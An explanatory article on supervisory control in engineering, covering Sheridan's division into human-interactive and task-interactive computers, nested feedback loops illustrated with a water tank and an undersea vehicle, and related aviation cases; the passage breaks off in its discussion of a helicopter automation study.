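# Human-interactive and task-interactive computers: the nested-loop architecture of supervisory control

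## Feedback loops and the human supervisor

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer, and the computer controls a machine or industrial process from moment to moment. A pilot who selects an altitude and leaves the autopilot to hold it works this way, as do chemical plant operators and a technician on a ship who directs a robot arm on the seabed. The person, called the supervisor, watches the results, changes the goals from time to time and steps in when something goes wrong. Much of the theory comes from Thomas Sheridan, a professor of engineering and applied psychology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the colleagues who worked with him from the 1960s onwards.

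*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), written for the US National Research Council, gives a strict definition of supervisory control. One or more people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors, actuators and the task environment.

### A loop around a water tank

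A tank that supplies a building with water, and whose level should stay at 100 centimetres, is an example of feedback control. The tank and its water are the controlled process, and 100 centimetres is the set point. A gauge, the sensor, measures the level. The error is the set point minus the measured level, and a controller uses it to compute how far the inlet valve should open. The motorised valve, which changes the flow, is the actuator. As water runs in, the level rises, the gauge measures the new level, and the controller computes a new opening. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarises a textbook chapter on the subject, defines feedback as an interaction in which two or more systems that change over time influence each other. The loop is closed while this circle of cause and effect is complete, and open when something breaks it.

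The simplest useful rule for the controller makes the inflow proportional to the error. Write *r* for the set point, *h* for the level, *e* for the error and *u* for the inflow:

*e* = *r* − *h*

*u* = *K* × *e*

The constant *K* is the gain, the amount of correction per unit of error. A toilet cistern follows the same rule without electronics. In the version that *Introduction to Feedback Control Systems* describes, a lever opens the valve in proportion to the error, and the lever's proportions set the gain.

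Suppose the tank holds 10 litres for every centimetre of depth, the building draws 2 litres a minute, and the gain is 0.5 litres a minute per centimetre of error. Inflow equals outflow when the error is 4 centimetres, so the water settles at 96. Doubling the gain raises that level to 98. It also speeds recovery from a disturbance, so the level closes about two thirds of its remaining distance in 10 minutes instead of 20. A small error persists in both cases because this controller lets in no water when the error is zero. Engineers usually remove the error with an integral term, which adds up past error and keeps adjusting the inflow until none remains.

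Delay keeps the gain from being set as high as the valve allows. Delay is the time between a change in the process and when the correction for it takes effect. If the reading reaches the controller several minutes late, the valve responds to an outdated water level, and with a high gain the water can overshoot the set point and swing around it. FBSwiki lists this risk of instability among the drawbacks of feedback, along with the random noise that a sensor feeds into the system.

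Open-loop control avoids both drawbacks by doing without the measurement. Bernhardsson (2020), in *Introduction to Control*, describes it as making a plan and executing it. A boiler on a timer works in open loop, burning for two hours every morning whether the house is freezing or already warm. A thermostat closes the loop by comparing the room temperature with the set point and switching the boiler accordingly. The timer is cheaper and has less to go wrong, and it may be good enough where conditions hardly vary. But it cannot correct for an open window or for its own errors.

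### Three ways for a person to run the tank

A person can also control the same tank, most directly by standing beside it, reading the gauge and turning the valve by hand. The closed loop then runs through the person, who does the controller's work. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history covering 1940 to 1985, traces the first models of people as controllers to the 1940s, when researchers in Britain and the United States described human operators with the same kinds of equations that they used for machines. Later work found that people adapt to whatever they are controlling, so that person and machine together behave much more regularly than the person does alone. Moving the operator to a control room with a screen and a switch changes how comfortable the job is, but the loop still runs through the operator.

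In another arrangement, a computer between the person and the tank only transforms signals. It draws the level as a graph and converts a command such as "add 200 litres" into a valve opening and a number of minutes. It does not check the gauge while carrying out the command, so its detailed action is open loop. If someone opens a tap downstairs in the meantime, the level ends up too low and stays there until the person sees the graph and issues another command.

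Under supervisory control in the strict sense, the person types in a set point of 100 and the computer reads the gauge and works the valve, so the person can look away.

If the person leaves for two hours just as the building's consumption doubles from 2 to 4 litres a minute, a valve set by hand to match the old consumption lets in 2 litres too few every minute. After two hours the tank has lost 240 litres, and the level has dropped by 24 centimetres and is still falling. The computer that only transforms signals does no better once it has finished its last command. With the closed loop and the higher of the two gains, the level falls from 98 to 96 centimetres and stops there.

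Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a broader sense of the term, which includes a computer that transforms data and commands without closing a loop. They add that the two cases may look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer and so may not know whether a given action includes any check on its own result. A supervisor who types "200 litres" or "100 centimetres" may see a report of success either way, but only the second command requires the computer to check the water level.

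Supervisory control does not require an advanced machine. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example, a lift attendant sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing of the doors. The "computer" is a set of relays. At the other extreme, systems accept elaborate instructions and offer advice. Designers can also choose something between direct and supervisory control, which Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, treats as the two ends of a spectrum. In Sheridan's history, when the process is far away, the computing is divided between a human-interactive computer near the supervisor and a task-interactive computer at the equipment.

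### The manager and the staff

The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with offices and workshops. A manager gives general directives, and staff understand them and turn them into detailed actions. The staff also gather detailed information about results and pass a summary up to the manager. Sheridan and Hennessy, who credit the comparison to a 1967 paper by Sheridan and his colleague W. R. Ferrell, conclude that the more intelligent the staff are, the less the manager has to be involved in the work. The same holds for automated subsystems. The supervisor's own activity also becomes "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor".

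The analogy describes the flow of commands and reports well, but it is less accurate about what happens when a command is wrong. A competent employee will usually query an absurd instruction, while a computer may not. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA study of partly automated aircraft, Wiener and Curry (1980) describe a crew who entered their starting position into an inertial navigation system, an automatic navigator, with a northern latitude instead of a southern one. A human navigator would have known which hemisphere the airport was in, but neither the system nor the crew caught the error until the aircraft was in the air. The aircraft had to turn back because the crew could not reset the system in flight.

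### How the arrangement became a research subject

Remote handling came first. Around 1945 Raymond Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, developed mechanical arms that let an operator outside a sealed room handle radioactive material inside it. According to Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, electrical and hydraulic drives and closed-circuit television soon allowed the operator to sit any distance away, and the US Navy and offshore oil firms mounted such arms on submersibles to replace divers. Ferrell's experiments of 1965 and the Surveyor missions to the Moon both showed that the delay caused by distance badly hampered an operator who tried to steer a remote device directly. Sheridan (1967), in an article written with Ferrell, proposed placing a computer-controlled unit on the spot that could make limited decisions under supervision from home base.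 Hill and Bliss, at Stanford Research Institute, later built a manipulator system with three increasingly automatic levels of supervisory control. They found an advantage for its programmed form both with a three-second delay and with none, so distance was not the only reason to use it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devoted the 188 pages of *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* to undersea work. Aviation also adopted supervisory control as cheap microprocessors took over functions in the cockpit, and Wiener and Curry wrote in 1980 that the question was now whether designers should automate a given function, not whether they could. In February 1983 the National Research Council brought nine specialists together in Florida to discuss how to study supervisory control. Their report, edited by Sheridan and Hennessy, covered aircraft, ships, power stations, factories and undersea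 robots under a single description, and acknowledged that the field was new to designing such systems.

The 1978 definition of supervisory control by Sheridan, Verplank and T. L. Brooks still reflects its origin in remote handling. It describes a "hierarchical control scheme" for a device with sensors, actuators and a computer. The device can make decisions and control itself, but only "over short periods and restricted conditions". A person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it.

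Brooks's experimental system at MIT, SUPERMAN, illustrates those phrases. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes how the operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine performs the well-defined subtasks, such as taking a nut off a bolt. The operator brought the arm to the nut and started a stored program. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If the force of the pull exceeded a preset limit, the nut was still on the thread and the arm repeated the cycle; if not, the nut was free and control returned to the operator. The feedback in this loop came from a force sensor instead of a level gauge. The "short period" was the time the arm took to remove one nut, and the "restricted condition" was that the operator had placed the gripper at a nut.

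In his later survey of teleoperation, Sheridan dropped the requirement that the subordinate machine in supervisory control be remote. An autopilot, for example, sits in the same aircraft as the pilot. The definition still required the layering of a person above a computer that closes its own loop.

### Three questions about the layers

Someone who turns a valve by hand is clearly in command. When a computer comes between the person and the valve, command is less clear and may be shared with people who are not present. Wiener and Curry describe a DC-9 taking off from Denver whose stall warning went off falsely at about 150 knots. The crew had a split second to decide whether to stop or continue the takeoff. They stopped, overran the runway and wrecked much of the aircraft. Wiener and Curry remark that automating this choice would have left it "in the hands of some distant software designer".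 The first question about any layered system is therefore which decisions belong to the supervisor, which belong to the computer, and which somebody made years earlier when writing the program.

A supervisor who relies on summaries cannot follow every event at the lower levels, and Sheridan and Hennessy doubt that a person could absorb all the relevant factors even with full access to them. Their ideal system provides all the information appropriate to the decision at hand and no more. Such a system is hard to build because the designer has to decide what to include in the summary before anyone knows which decision will arise.

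A human supervisor can miss a fault even when instruments and alarms signal it. On a clear night in December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami when a light that confirms the landing gear's position failed to come on. The crew put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet and turned to the problem. The captain and first officer took out the bulb fitting and had trouble reassembling it. Meanwhile, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The instruments showed the descent, an altitude alert chimed, and a radar operator in Miami who saw the aircraft losing height radioed an ambiguous question. The crew flew into the ground without noticing that they had left 2,000 feet.

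## The human-interactive computer and the task-interactive computer

The answers to all three questions depend on how the computing is divided. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divides it between two kinds of computer. The human-interactive computer (HIS) communicates with the supervisor. The task-interactive computer (TIS) is located at the equipment and controls it through sensors and actuators. For example, to direct an undersea robot arm, a technician types commands into an HIS on the ship, and a TIS in the vehicle drives the arm's joints.

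### From one computer to two

Sheridan builds up to this pair in a series of block diagrams. The first has only a person and a controlled process, joined by displays in one direction and controls in the other. A later diagram places a computer between them, where two loops meet. In the upper loop, the person sends commands to the computer and gets information back. In the lower loop, the computer drives the process and reads its measurements. The later diagram also narrows what counts as the controlled process. In the first diagram, an aircraft's onboard computer is part of the process the pilot controls. Once the computer has its own box, "the process" means only what lies beyond it.

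His next diagram splits the computer into the HIS, which deals with the person, and the TIS, which deals with the process. There may be many TISs. Both loops remain, and the diagram adds a connection between the computers, which may be long, slow or shared with other equipment.

Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは* ("What is supervisory control?"), describes the same pair and places the lower computer near the controlled object. *Supervisory Control*, an unsigned engineering article, adds that the upper one is typically in a control room, a cockpit or a nearby office. The division of work is as follows:

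| | Human-interactive computer (HIS) | Task-interactive computer (TIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Near the supervisor | At the equipment |
| Inputs | Commands and questions from the supervisor; data from the TIS | Subgoals and conditional steps from the HIS; signals from the sensors |
| Outputs | Subgoals for the TIS; summaries and advice for the supervisor | Signals to the actuators; data on the state of the process for the HIS |
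| Language | Words, symbols and graphics that suit a person | Set points, positions and program steps; electrical signals on the side of the process |

Sheridan says the HIS helps the supervisor plan, "teach" the TIS (give it commands), monitor the work, discover when a task has finished or failed, intervene, and learn from experience. He compares the TIS to "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots".

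The S in HIS and TIS causes some confusion. In the body of Sheridan's text it stands for "subsystem", but in his glossary it stands for "system", which is broader. There, the human-interactive system also includes the displays, the hand controls and the person, and the task-interactive system includes the controlled process. The glossary gives this broader definition under "task interactive computer", which makes the computer a part of itself. Inagaki avoids this problem by abbreviating the computers as HIC and TIC. HIS and TIS are clearest as names for the computers alone, excluding the supervisor and the controlled process.

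The names were in print by March 1984, the date of Sheridan's text. He may have used them earlier, in two MIT reports from 1982 and 1983 that he cites for examples. Sheridan and Hennessy cite him for the two levels in their workshop report, also published in 1984. The two-computer arrangement is probably older than the names. The 1978 definition of supervisory control mentions only one computer, the one in the device, and the abstract of Sheridan and Verplank's report of that year refers to "semiautonomous systems" without dividing the computing. However, engineers who planned an undersea test vehicle with one computer on the surface and another on board cited the 1978 report for the concept. They evidently connected the report with a two-computer arrangement, though this does not establish that it contained a diagram of one.

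### What crosses the gap

Suppose the water tank from the earlier example is several kilometres from the control room, and the supervisor asks the HIS to have it full by seven in the morning. The HIS converts this request into subgoals. The TIS should hold the level at 60 centimetres until five o'clock and then raise it to 100. If the supply pressure drops below a certain value, the TIS should close the valve and report. This last instruction is a conditional step, like the force check in the nut-removal program, and the TIS can carry it out without further instructions.

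The TIS sends back the water level, the valve opening and a notice when it completes a subgoal or fails to reach it. The HIS can use these to forecast that the tank will be full by 6:40. Sheridan's later survey of telerobotics gives a longer list of what a supervisor may communicate, including constraints, contingencies and assumptions as well as orders. The supervisor receives reports of accomplishments and difficulties and can request the raw sensor data.

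Sheridan describes the connection between the computers as a gap in both space and time. The link may have limited bandwidth, so that it carries only so much data per second. It may also delay signals, as when a signal takes roughly three seconds to reach the Moon and return. Or the computers may multiplex the link, taking turns to use it.

Multiplexing creates a delay even where signals travel almost instantly. If one HIS serves 20 tanks over a shared line and spends three seconds on each, it returns to each tank once a minute, so the level on the supervisor's screen can be a minute old. If a tank holds 10 litres per centimetre of depth and loses 2 litres a minute, the displayed level is wrong by at most 0.2 centimetres, which the supervisor can ignore. But if a burst pipe drains 200 litres a minute, the level can fall 20 centimetres before the next reading.

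The division of work also reduces the load on the line. If each gauge produces ten 16-bit readings a second, the 20 gauges together produce 3,200 bits a second. Sending one reading per tank per minute takes only about 5 bits a second. This is enough for the HIS because each TIS uses the detailed readings locally.

One supervisor and one HIS can thus serve many TIS, an arrangement known as fan-out. Sheridan and Hennessy call it a proven principle of organisation in physical and biological systems. *Supervisory Control* compares it to the nervous system of higher animals, in which the brain sends commands to local nerve centres. These centres then close the control loops for movement through receptors in the muscles, tendons and skin.

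However, Sheridan and Hennessy conjecture, without measurements, that a wider span of control makes an inappropriate action more likely to lead to loss of control, unless the subordinate units interpret general commands for themselves. If a supervisor orders all 20 tanks to hold 100 centimetres and one is only 90 centimetres deep, that tank overflows unless its TIS has a limit of its own. Sheridan and Hennessy also count coupling between units as a source of complexity. Twenty tanks with separate supplies are easier to supervise than 20 on a single water main, where opening one valve lowers the pressure at the others.

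### Advice without commands

Besides passing on commands and data, the HIS answers the supervisor's questions. Sheridan divides it into a decision aid, which answers these questions, and a part that commands and coordinates the TIS. If the decision aid recommends closing a valve, the valve stays open until the supervisor gives the order. Sheridan compares the decision aid to a policy or research staff and the commanding part to a production or command staff. He adds that the two are not cleanly separated in animals, human organisations or computers.

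A person can fill the same role, as a coach does by shouting advice to an athlete. When that person may also command the equipment, Sheridan draws a more complicated diagram in which two operators share the system.

The decision aid may receive measurements that the supervisor does not see, and may lack information that the supervisor has. Its recommendation can therefore differ from the supervisor's conclusion even if each follows correctly from the information available. For example, an operator who knows that a repair crew has shut a pipe may be right to reject a recommendation to send more water through it.

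To advise on a process, the decision aid needs a model of it, such as a set of equations or if–then rules. The supervisor can then ask what would happen if a certain valve closed, and the computer can answer by running the model faster than real time. Sheridan's survey describes a planning simulator that works this way. The operator tries commands on the model until satisfied with the result, and only then sends them to the real equipment. Sheridan and Hennessy also propose that the system keep a history of its operation so it can answer questions about what happened and when.

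Sheridan reports two sets of early experiments at MIT with aids of this kind. In one, Leon Charny gave people a grid of time steps and positions with a reward in every cell, and asked them to find the path with the largest total reward. The path could move only to an adjacent position at each time step. Brighter cells on the display held larger rewards, but people could not easily pick out the best path by eye. Results were also disappointing when the person chose a few points and the computer connected them by always taking the most rewarding next step. People did much better when the computer calculated the best path between the chosen points. This also took less computing than a search of the whole grid, because the person's choices ruled out large parts of it. Sheridan gives no scores for these first trials. He acknowledges that a search of the whole grid could find a better path than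 the person and computer together, although this had not happened so far.

The other project was F. J. Laritz's program for diagnosing faults in electrical networks. Laritz experimented with a network that had eight possible faults and wrote the program's rules himself. The program was right in all nine tests that involved one complete fault or none. With two faults at once, it was right in 16 to 18 of 28 tests, depending on how it combined the rules. It identified at most 4 of 8 partial faults. Laritz was both the researcher and the only expert, so other people's rules might do better or worse. Still, the drop in accuracy is a good reason for a supervisor to check such advice before turning it into a command.

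### Closing a loop or only translating

An HIS with a TIS below it meets Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition of supervisory control because the TIS acts on new measurements between commands, with what they call "only blanket authorization and adjustment" from the supervisor. A computer that merely transforms commands or data meets only their broad definition.

The difference can be written briefly. Let *c* be the supervisor's command, *y*(*t*) the measurement at time *t*, and *u*(*t*) the signal that the computer sends to the actuator. A computer that only translates commands follows a rule of the form

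*u*(*t*) = *f*(*c*, *t*)

while a computer that closes the loop follows

*u*(*t*) = *f*(*c*, *t*, *y*(*t*))

If the process behaves exactly as the programmer expected, the two rules can produce the same signals, so the supervisor may not be able to tell them apart. After a disturbance, only the second computer changes its signal to the valve.

A gauge reading on the screen does not prove that the computer uses the measurement for control, because the computer may only display it. To find out, somebody has to read the program or disturb the process and see whether the valve responds.

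Taken literally, the broad definition covers a person who turns a valve by hand while watching a computer-drawn summary of the plant, although this is manual control by any ordinary standard. The strict definition is more useful for working out who corrects an error, since it shows whether the computer can do so without a new command.

Sheridan's glossary contains another definition of supervisory control, in which a person interprets events with the help of a computer and gives subgoals to a computer that tries to achieve them. This definition requires computer help with both understanding the process and controlling it.

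### Four cases at the boundary

Sheridan and Hennessy illustrate supervisory control at its simplest with a lift attendant who presses a button to reopen closing doors, but the example fits their strict definition poorly. The attendant notices the passenger, and the relays only carry out the order. If the relays close the doors on a timer, the only loop may be a minor one, such as a switch that stops the motor when the doors meet. The example would fit better with a light beam across the doorway, because the relays could then reopen the doors for a passenger the attendant had missed. The button is hardly an HIS, since it neither interprets a command nor summarises anything.

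A thermostat has a sensor and an actuator joined in a continuous loop, which the lift may lack. It meets the strict definition if so simple a device counts as a computer, and it should count if the lift's relays do. But the dial does almost nothing that an HIS does, because when the resident sets it to 20 degrees, that number is already the set point. The thermostat also fails the glossary's definition, because the resident can judge the result by feeling the air, without a computer's help. It is a TIS with almost no HIS, the reverse of a computer that only translates commands. A heating system with a phone app comes closer to having both. The resident enters the hours when people are at home, the app converts them into a schedule of set points, and the thermostat holds each one in turn.

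An airliner has both layers, but its flight management system belongs partly to each. The crew enter a route into this system, which calculates the path along with target heights and speeds. The part that accepts the route and displays progress along it is the HIS. Another part compares the aircraft's position with the route and changes the steering target when wind pushes the aircraft sideways. This is a closed loop through sensors, so that part acts as a TIS. The autopilot, which moves the control surfaces to meet the steering targets, also belongs to the TIS. The crew can bypass the flight management system by setting a heading or height on a panel connected to the autopilot, which leaves little of the HIS except some knobs and a display.

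Sheridan excludes computer programs that advise on medical diagnosis and treatment, geological prospecting, or the configuration of computer systems. Such a program is a decision aid without the rest of the system. A doctor describes the patient, reads the advice and treats the patient by other means, so no command passes through the computer. A program that condensed readings from bedside monitors into one display would come closer to the broad definition, but it would still not fit Sheridan and Hennessy's general description, in which the supervisor deals with a semiautomatic process through the computer. An insulin pump that measures blood sugar and adjusts the dose between changes of target meets even the strict definition. It might rely on the same medical knowledge as the advice program, but it also acts on the patient. Sheridan also mentions plans to put decision aids into nuclear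 power stations. These would belong to an HIS because they would advise people who already control the plant through computers.

### One machine or two

Sheridan is not consistent about whether the HIS and the TIS must be separate machines. His text describes "a clean physical separation" between them, but his glossary defines the human-interactive computer as "a computer or part of a computer". The glossary definition fits actual systems better. The description of SUPERMAN, the MIT manipulator system that removed nuts, refers to a single computer with several states. It accepted a new series of commands from the operator in one state and carried them out in another. A small industrial computer can likewise both draw an operator's screen and run the control loop for a valve.

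Sheridan and Hennessy consider two subsystems to be at different levels if control passes in only one direction between them. For example, the screen program and the valve program are at different levels if the screen program can change the valve program's set point, while the valve program can only send information back. The test applies whether they run on one processor or on computers far apart.

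In telerobotics, the functions are usually divided by location as well. Niemeyer and colleagues distinguish a local site, where the operator works with displays and input devices, from a remote site, which contains the robot with its sensors and control elements. The distance between the sites makes a second computer useful, whereas the designer of a factory machine may choose to use one computer or two.

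If the HIS and TIS are two programs on one computer, they can exchange data with almost no delay, but they share a power supply, and a crash stops both. If they run on separate machines, the TIS can continue to hold its last set point after the HIS fails or the cable between them breaks.

### Other uses of the name

The term "supervisory control" also appears in SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a class of industrial systems for monitoring and operating equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines, power grids and waterworks. A central station collects measurements from field units and sends them commands. This station, with its operator screens, corresponds to the HIS. A field unit is a TIS only if it closes a local loop, as a programmable controller does when it holds the pressure in a pipeline. A unit that only forwards readings and opens a circuit breaker on command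 is not a TIS, so a SCADA system made up of such units is supervisory control only in the broad sense. Conversely, a pilot using an autopilot exercises supervisory control in the strict sense without any SCADA system.

In the theory of discrete-event systems that P. J. Ramadge and W. M. Wonham developed in the 1980s, the supervisor is a mathematical rule rather than a person. The rule, usually written as a program, tracks a sequence of events and blocks some of the events that could come next. An event is controllable if the supervisor can prevent it and uncontrollable otherwise. Starting a machine is typically controllable, while a breakdown is not.

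The main question is which specifications a supervisor of this kind can enforce. Let *L* be the set of event sequences that the plant can produce, and *K* a non-empty subset of *L* that contains the permitted sequences. Every initial part of a permitted sequence must itself be permitted. If Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events and the supervisor can observe every event, it can restrict the plant to exactly *K* if and only if

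*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

Here *K*Σᵤ means all permitted sequences with one uncontrollable event added at the end. The condition requires that no uncontrollable event the plant can produce turns a permitted sequence into a forbidden one.

Suppose a machine puts each finished part on a shelf that holds only one. The supervisor can prevent the machine from starting, but not from finishing once it has started. A specification therefore fails the condition if it lets the machine start while the shelf is full but forbids it to finish until somebody clears the shelf. The supervisor has to forbid the start until the shelf is empty. Unlike Sheridan's human supervisor, this supervisor does not set goals or read summaries. It could run inside a TIS as one of the programs the human supervises.

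## How the control loops are nested

A system with an HIS above a TIS has at least two feedback loops, one inside the other. The local loop runs from the sensor through the TIS to the actuator and back through the process. The supervisory loop includes the same equipment and extends through the HIS to the supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy also use "inner" and "outer" for the shorter and longer cycles in the supervisor's own work, such as nudging a set point or revising a plan. The two uses are easy to confuse because even the supervisor's shortest cycle lies outside the local loop.

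### One signal around each loop

At the higher of its two gains, the water tank's TIS lets in 1 litre a minute for every centimetre of error. The set point is 100 centimetres, the building draws 2 litres a minute, and the level has settled at 98. Someone opens a tap that draws another litre a minute, and after a minute the level has dropped by about 0.1 centimetres. The gauge sends the lower reading to the TIS, which computes an error of 2.1 centimetres and opens the valve to let in 2.1 litres a minute. The extra water slows the fall, and the next reading reflects this. The signal has now gone once around the local loop without any action from the control room. After many more rounds the level settles at 97.

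The TIS also sends the same reading up to the HIS, which adds it to a graph and forecasts a level of 97. The supervisor wants 98 and asks for one more centimetre. The HIS converts the request into a set point of 101, the TIS computes a larger error and opens the valve further, and the level climbs back to 98. The new reading then appears on the supervisor's screen, which completes the supervisory loop.

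Inagaki describes the HIS as interpreting both the instructions going down and the signals coming up. The supervisory loop therefore contains two conversions that the local loop lacks, and each takes time and can go wrong.

Faults at different points in the circuit show that the local loop is nested inside the supervisory loop. A cable fault between the HIS and the TIS opens the supervisory loop but leaves the local loop closed, while a broken gauge opens both.

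The two loops in Sheridan's diagram are nested, although the diagram stacks them one above the other, because the information on the screen comes from the process and the commands eventually reach it.

Some exchanges do stay between the person and the HIS. Sheridan described them in a keynote paper in Parker and Weisbin's edited volume, *1988 Workshop on Human-Machine Symbiotic Systems Proceedings*. The person has to communicate intent to the computer, the computer has to communicate the state of the system to the person, and each kind of message needs a return path for clarification. Sheridan calls this a closed loop, or a dialog. If the supervisor types "fill the tank" and the HIS displays a request to choose among 20 tanks, the supervisor can correct the command before any valve moves. Such a loop could have helped the crew who entered a northern latitude at a southern airport, since the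 HIS would have displayed a request to confirm the hemisphere before takeoff.

### The supervisor's own loops

Sheridan and Hennessy arrange the supervisor's tasks in five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring includes small adjustments, while intervening means bypassing the automatic controller. The steps do not form a single circle, because the supervisor can go back from one to another at three points, with different delays:

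| Loop | Steps in the loop | Delay | What the supervisor handles there | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | Monitoring and adjusting | None or short | Normal operation, including changes of set point | Raising the set point by a centimetre |
| Intermediate | Intervening and instructing again | Intermediate | Minor starts, stops and faults | Stopping the inflow while a plumber replaces a joint, then restarting it |
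| Outer | Learning and planning again | Long | Major starts, stops and faults | Rewriting the filling schedule after a month of morning shortages |

In this table, raising a set point is part of the inner loop, but it takes one full cycle of the supervisory loop. The tank has four loops, including the local loop, and the TIS runs the fastest one by itself.

Sheridan and Hennessy rank the delays but do not give them in minutes or hours. No single set of times would fit every system. A pilot may intervene and enter a new altitude within seconds, while the operators of a chemical plant may need a shift to stop and restart a process. Sheridan and Hennessy advise judging the importance of each function separately for starting and stopping, normal operation, fault management and maintenance. Planning matters mainly for starting and stopping, while monitoring matters in all four.

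Sheridan's keynote paper similarly separates off-line activities from those during operation. Off-line, the operator learns how the equipment behaves, draws lessons from past runs, makes general and contingency plans, and explores trade-offs between conflicting objectives. During operation, the operator decides where to point the sensors, watches for failures, makes control decisions and gives them to the computer. The off-line work corresponds to the outer loop, and it can change what counts as a good result. For example, a waterworks manager may decide after a year that cheap night-time pumping is worth an occasional low water level in the evening. The operator on duty takes that decision as given when adjusting set points.

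The most dangerous faults do not fully fit this ranking, because the fastest loop responds to them first and the supervisor's slower loops handle what follows. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a nuclear power plant, an electronic trigger starts the emergency systems in extreme cases, inserting boron rods or injecting coolant at high pressure. The human supervisor then takes the follow-up actions, and manages less threatening failures without the automatic safeguards.

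### Why the outer loop has to be slower

Suppose an undersea vehicle has to hold its position beside a wellhead. Let *y* be its distance from the right spot in metres, *x* its speed, and *r* the speed that the outer loop commands. A prime marks a rate of change per second. The inner loop brings the actual speed towards the commanded speed, and the speed changes the position:

*x*′ = *a*(*r* − *x*)

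*y*′ = *x*

The outer loop commands a speed towards the target in proportion to the distance:

*r* = −*ky*

The constant *a* expresses how quickly the vehicle takes up a new speed, and *k* how much speed the outer loop commands for each metre of distance. Because *x* is the rate of change of *y*, the three equations combine into one:

*y*″ + *ay*′ + *aky* = 0

Its solutions are exponentials of the form *e*^(*st*), where *s* satisfies the characteristic equation

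*s*² + *as* + *ak* = 0

Engineers compare such an equation with the standard form *s*² + 2*ζωs* + *ω*², in which *ω* is the natural frequency and *ζ* the damping ratio. Here *ω* = √(*ak*), and therefore

*ζ* = *a* / (2√(*ak*)) = ½√(*a*/*k*)

Only the ratio of the two speeds affects the damping. At a damping ratio of 1 or more, a vehicle that starts from rest approaches the target without passing it. Below 1, it overshoots and swings back. Suppose *k* is 0.1 per second, so that the outer loop commands 1 metre a second at a distance of 10 metres, and the vehicle starts there at rest:

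| *a*/*k* | Time for the inner loop to close about two thirds of a speed error | Damping ratio | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 seconds | 1 | None |
| 1 | 10 seconds | 0.5 | 1.6 metres |
| 0.25 | 40 seconds | 0.25 | 4.4 metres |

The vehicle overshoots because it is still moving when it reaches the target, which is when the outer loop commands zero speed. A fast inner loop has nearly stopped the vehicle by then. In the slowest case, the vehicle is still drifting outwards about a minute after it set off.

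Raising *k* helps only up to a point. Once the ratio *a*/*k* falls below 4, the swings die away in proportion to *e*^(−*at*/2). This expression does not contain *k*, so the inner loop limits how quickly the swings fade. If *a* is 0.4 and the designer raises *k* from 0.1 to 0.4, the vehicle reaches the target sooner but overshoots it by 1.6 metres.

A large ratio also lets the designer of the outer loop assume that the vehicle takes up every commanded speed instantly. With *a* ten times *k*, the slower of the two exponentials decays at 0.113 per second, about 13 percent faster than the 0.1 per second this assumption gives. Engineers call this time-scale separation. It allows an HIS to work with set points and target positions without accounting for how the thrusters or valves move to reach them.

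The ratio can change during operation. If the automatic speed controller fails and a person holds the speed by hand, *a* may drop from 0.4 to 0.1. Position commands that previously stopped the vehicle without overshoot then carry it 1.6 metres too far. Parker and Weisbin report that a discussion group at the Oak Ridge workshop recommended research on stability in systems where the division between manual and automatic control shifts over time. In the keynote, Sheridan warns that when a remote arm follows the operator's hand and feeds force back to it, the pair will oscillate unless the gains are carefully adjusted.

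### What continuous equations omit

For positive *a* and *k*, the vehicle in these equations always settles, though a slow inner loop makes its swings larger and longer. This result overstates the stability of a system with a human supervisor, because the equations update the speed command continuously, whereas a supervisor reads a display, issues a command and turns to something else.

A rough correction is easy to work out. Suppose the vehicle takes up each new speed at once, and the supervisor looks every *T* seconds, applies the same rule and leaves the speed unchanged until the next look. The distance at the next look is then

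*y*ₙₑₓₜ = (1 − *kT*)*y*

When *k* is 0.1 and the supervisor looks every 10 seconds, the vehicle covers its 10 metres in exactly one interval. If the supervisor looks every 15 seconds, the vehicle is 5 metres past the target at the next look, and each later error is half the one before. If the supervisor looks only every 25 seconds, the vehicle is 15 metres past the target at the next look and 22.5 metres short of it at the one after. The errors grow whenever *kT* exceeds 2, even though the inner loop in this version is infinitely fast.

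This equation also omits that a real supervisor would see the swings growing and change the rule. The usual remedy is for the supervisor to give the TIS a target position instead of a speed. The TIS can then run the position loop as well as the speed loop, which moves the boundary between person and machine outwards by one loop. The supervisor then needs to look only occasionally.

### A helicopter with its inner loops automated

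Hess and McNally (1986), in *Automation Effects in a Multiloop Manual Control System*, studied how moving that boundary affects the person. Participants controlled the forward and backward motion of a simulated hovering helicopter. A pilot cannot directly command a helicopter's position. The stick changes its tilt, the tilt makes it accelerate, and the acceleration changes its speed, which changes its position. A pilot holding a hover by hand therefore has to manage tilt, speed and position together.

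The experimenters extended automatic stabilisation in the same order, from the helicopter's attitude, or tilt, to its velocity and then its position. They also automated the display with a flight director, an instrument that combines several measurements into an indication of how to move the stick. A pilot who follows a flight director still closes the loop by hand, but no longer has to work out the correction from separate readings. In Sheridan's terms, the stabilisation is TIS work and the flight director is HIS work.

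Hess and McNally describe the resulting arrangement as "a simple stereotype of a hierarchical control system". They modelled the operators with crossover models, which treat person and machine as a single unit. In its simplest form, and over the range of frequencies that matters most for stability, such a model amounts to

*y*′(*t*) = *ω*꜀ × *e*(*t* − *τ*)

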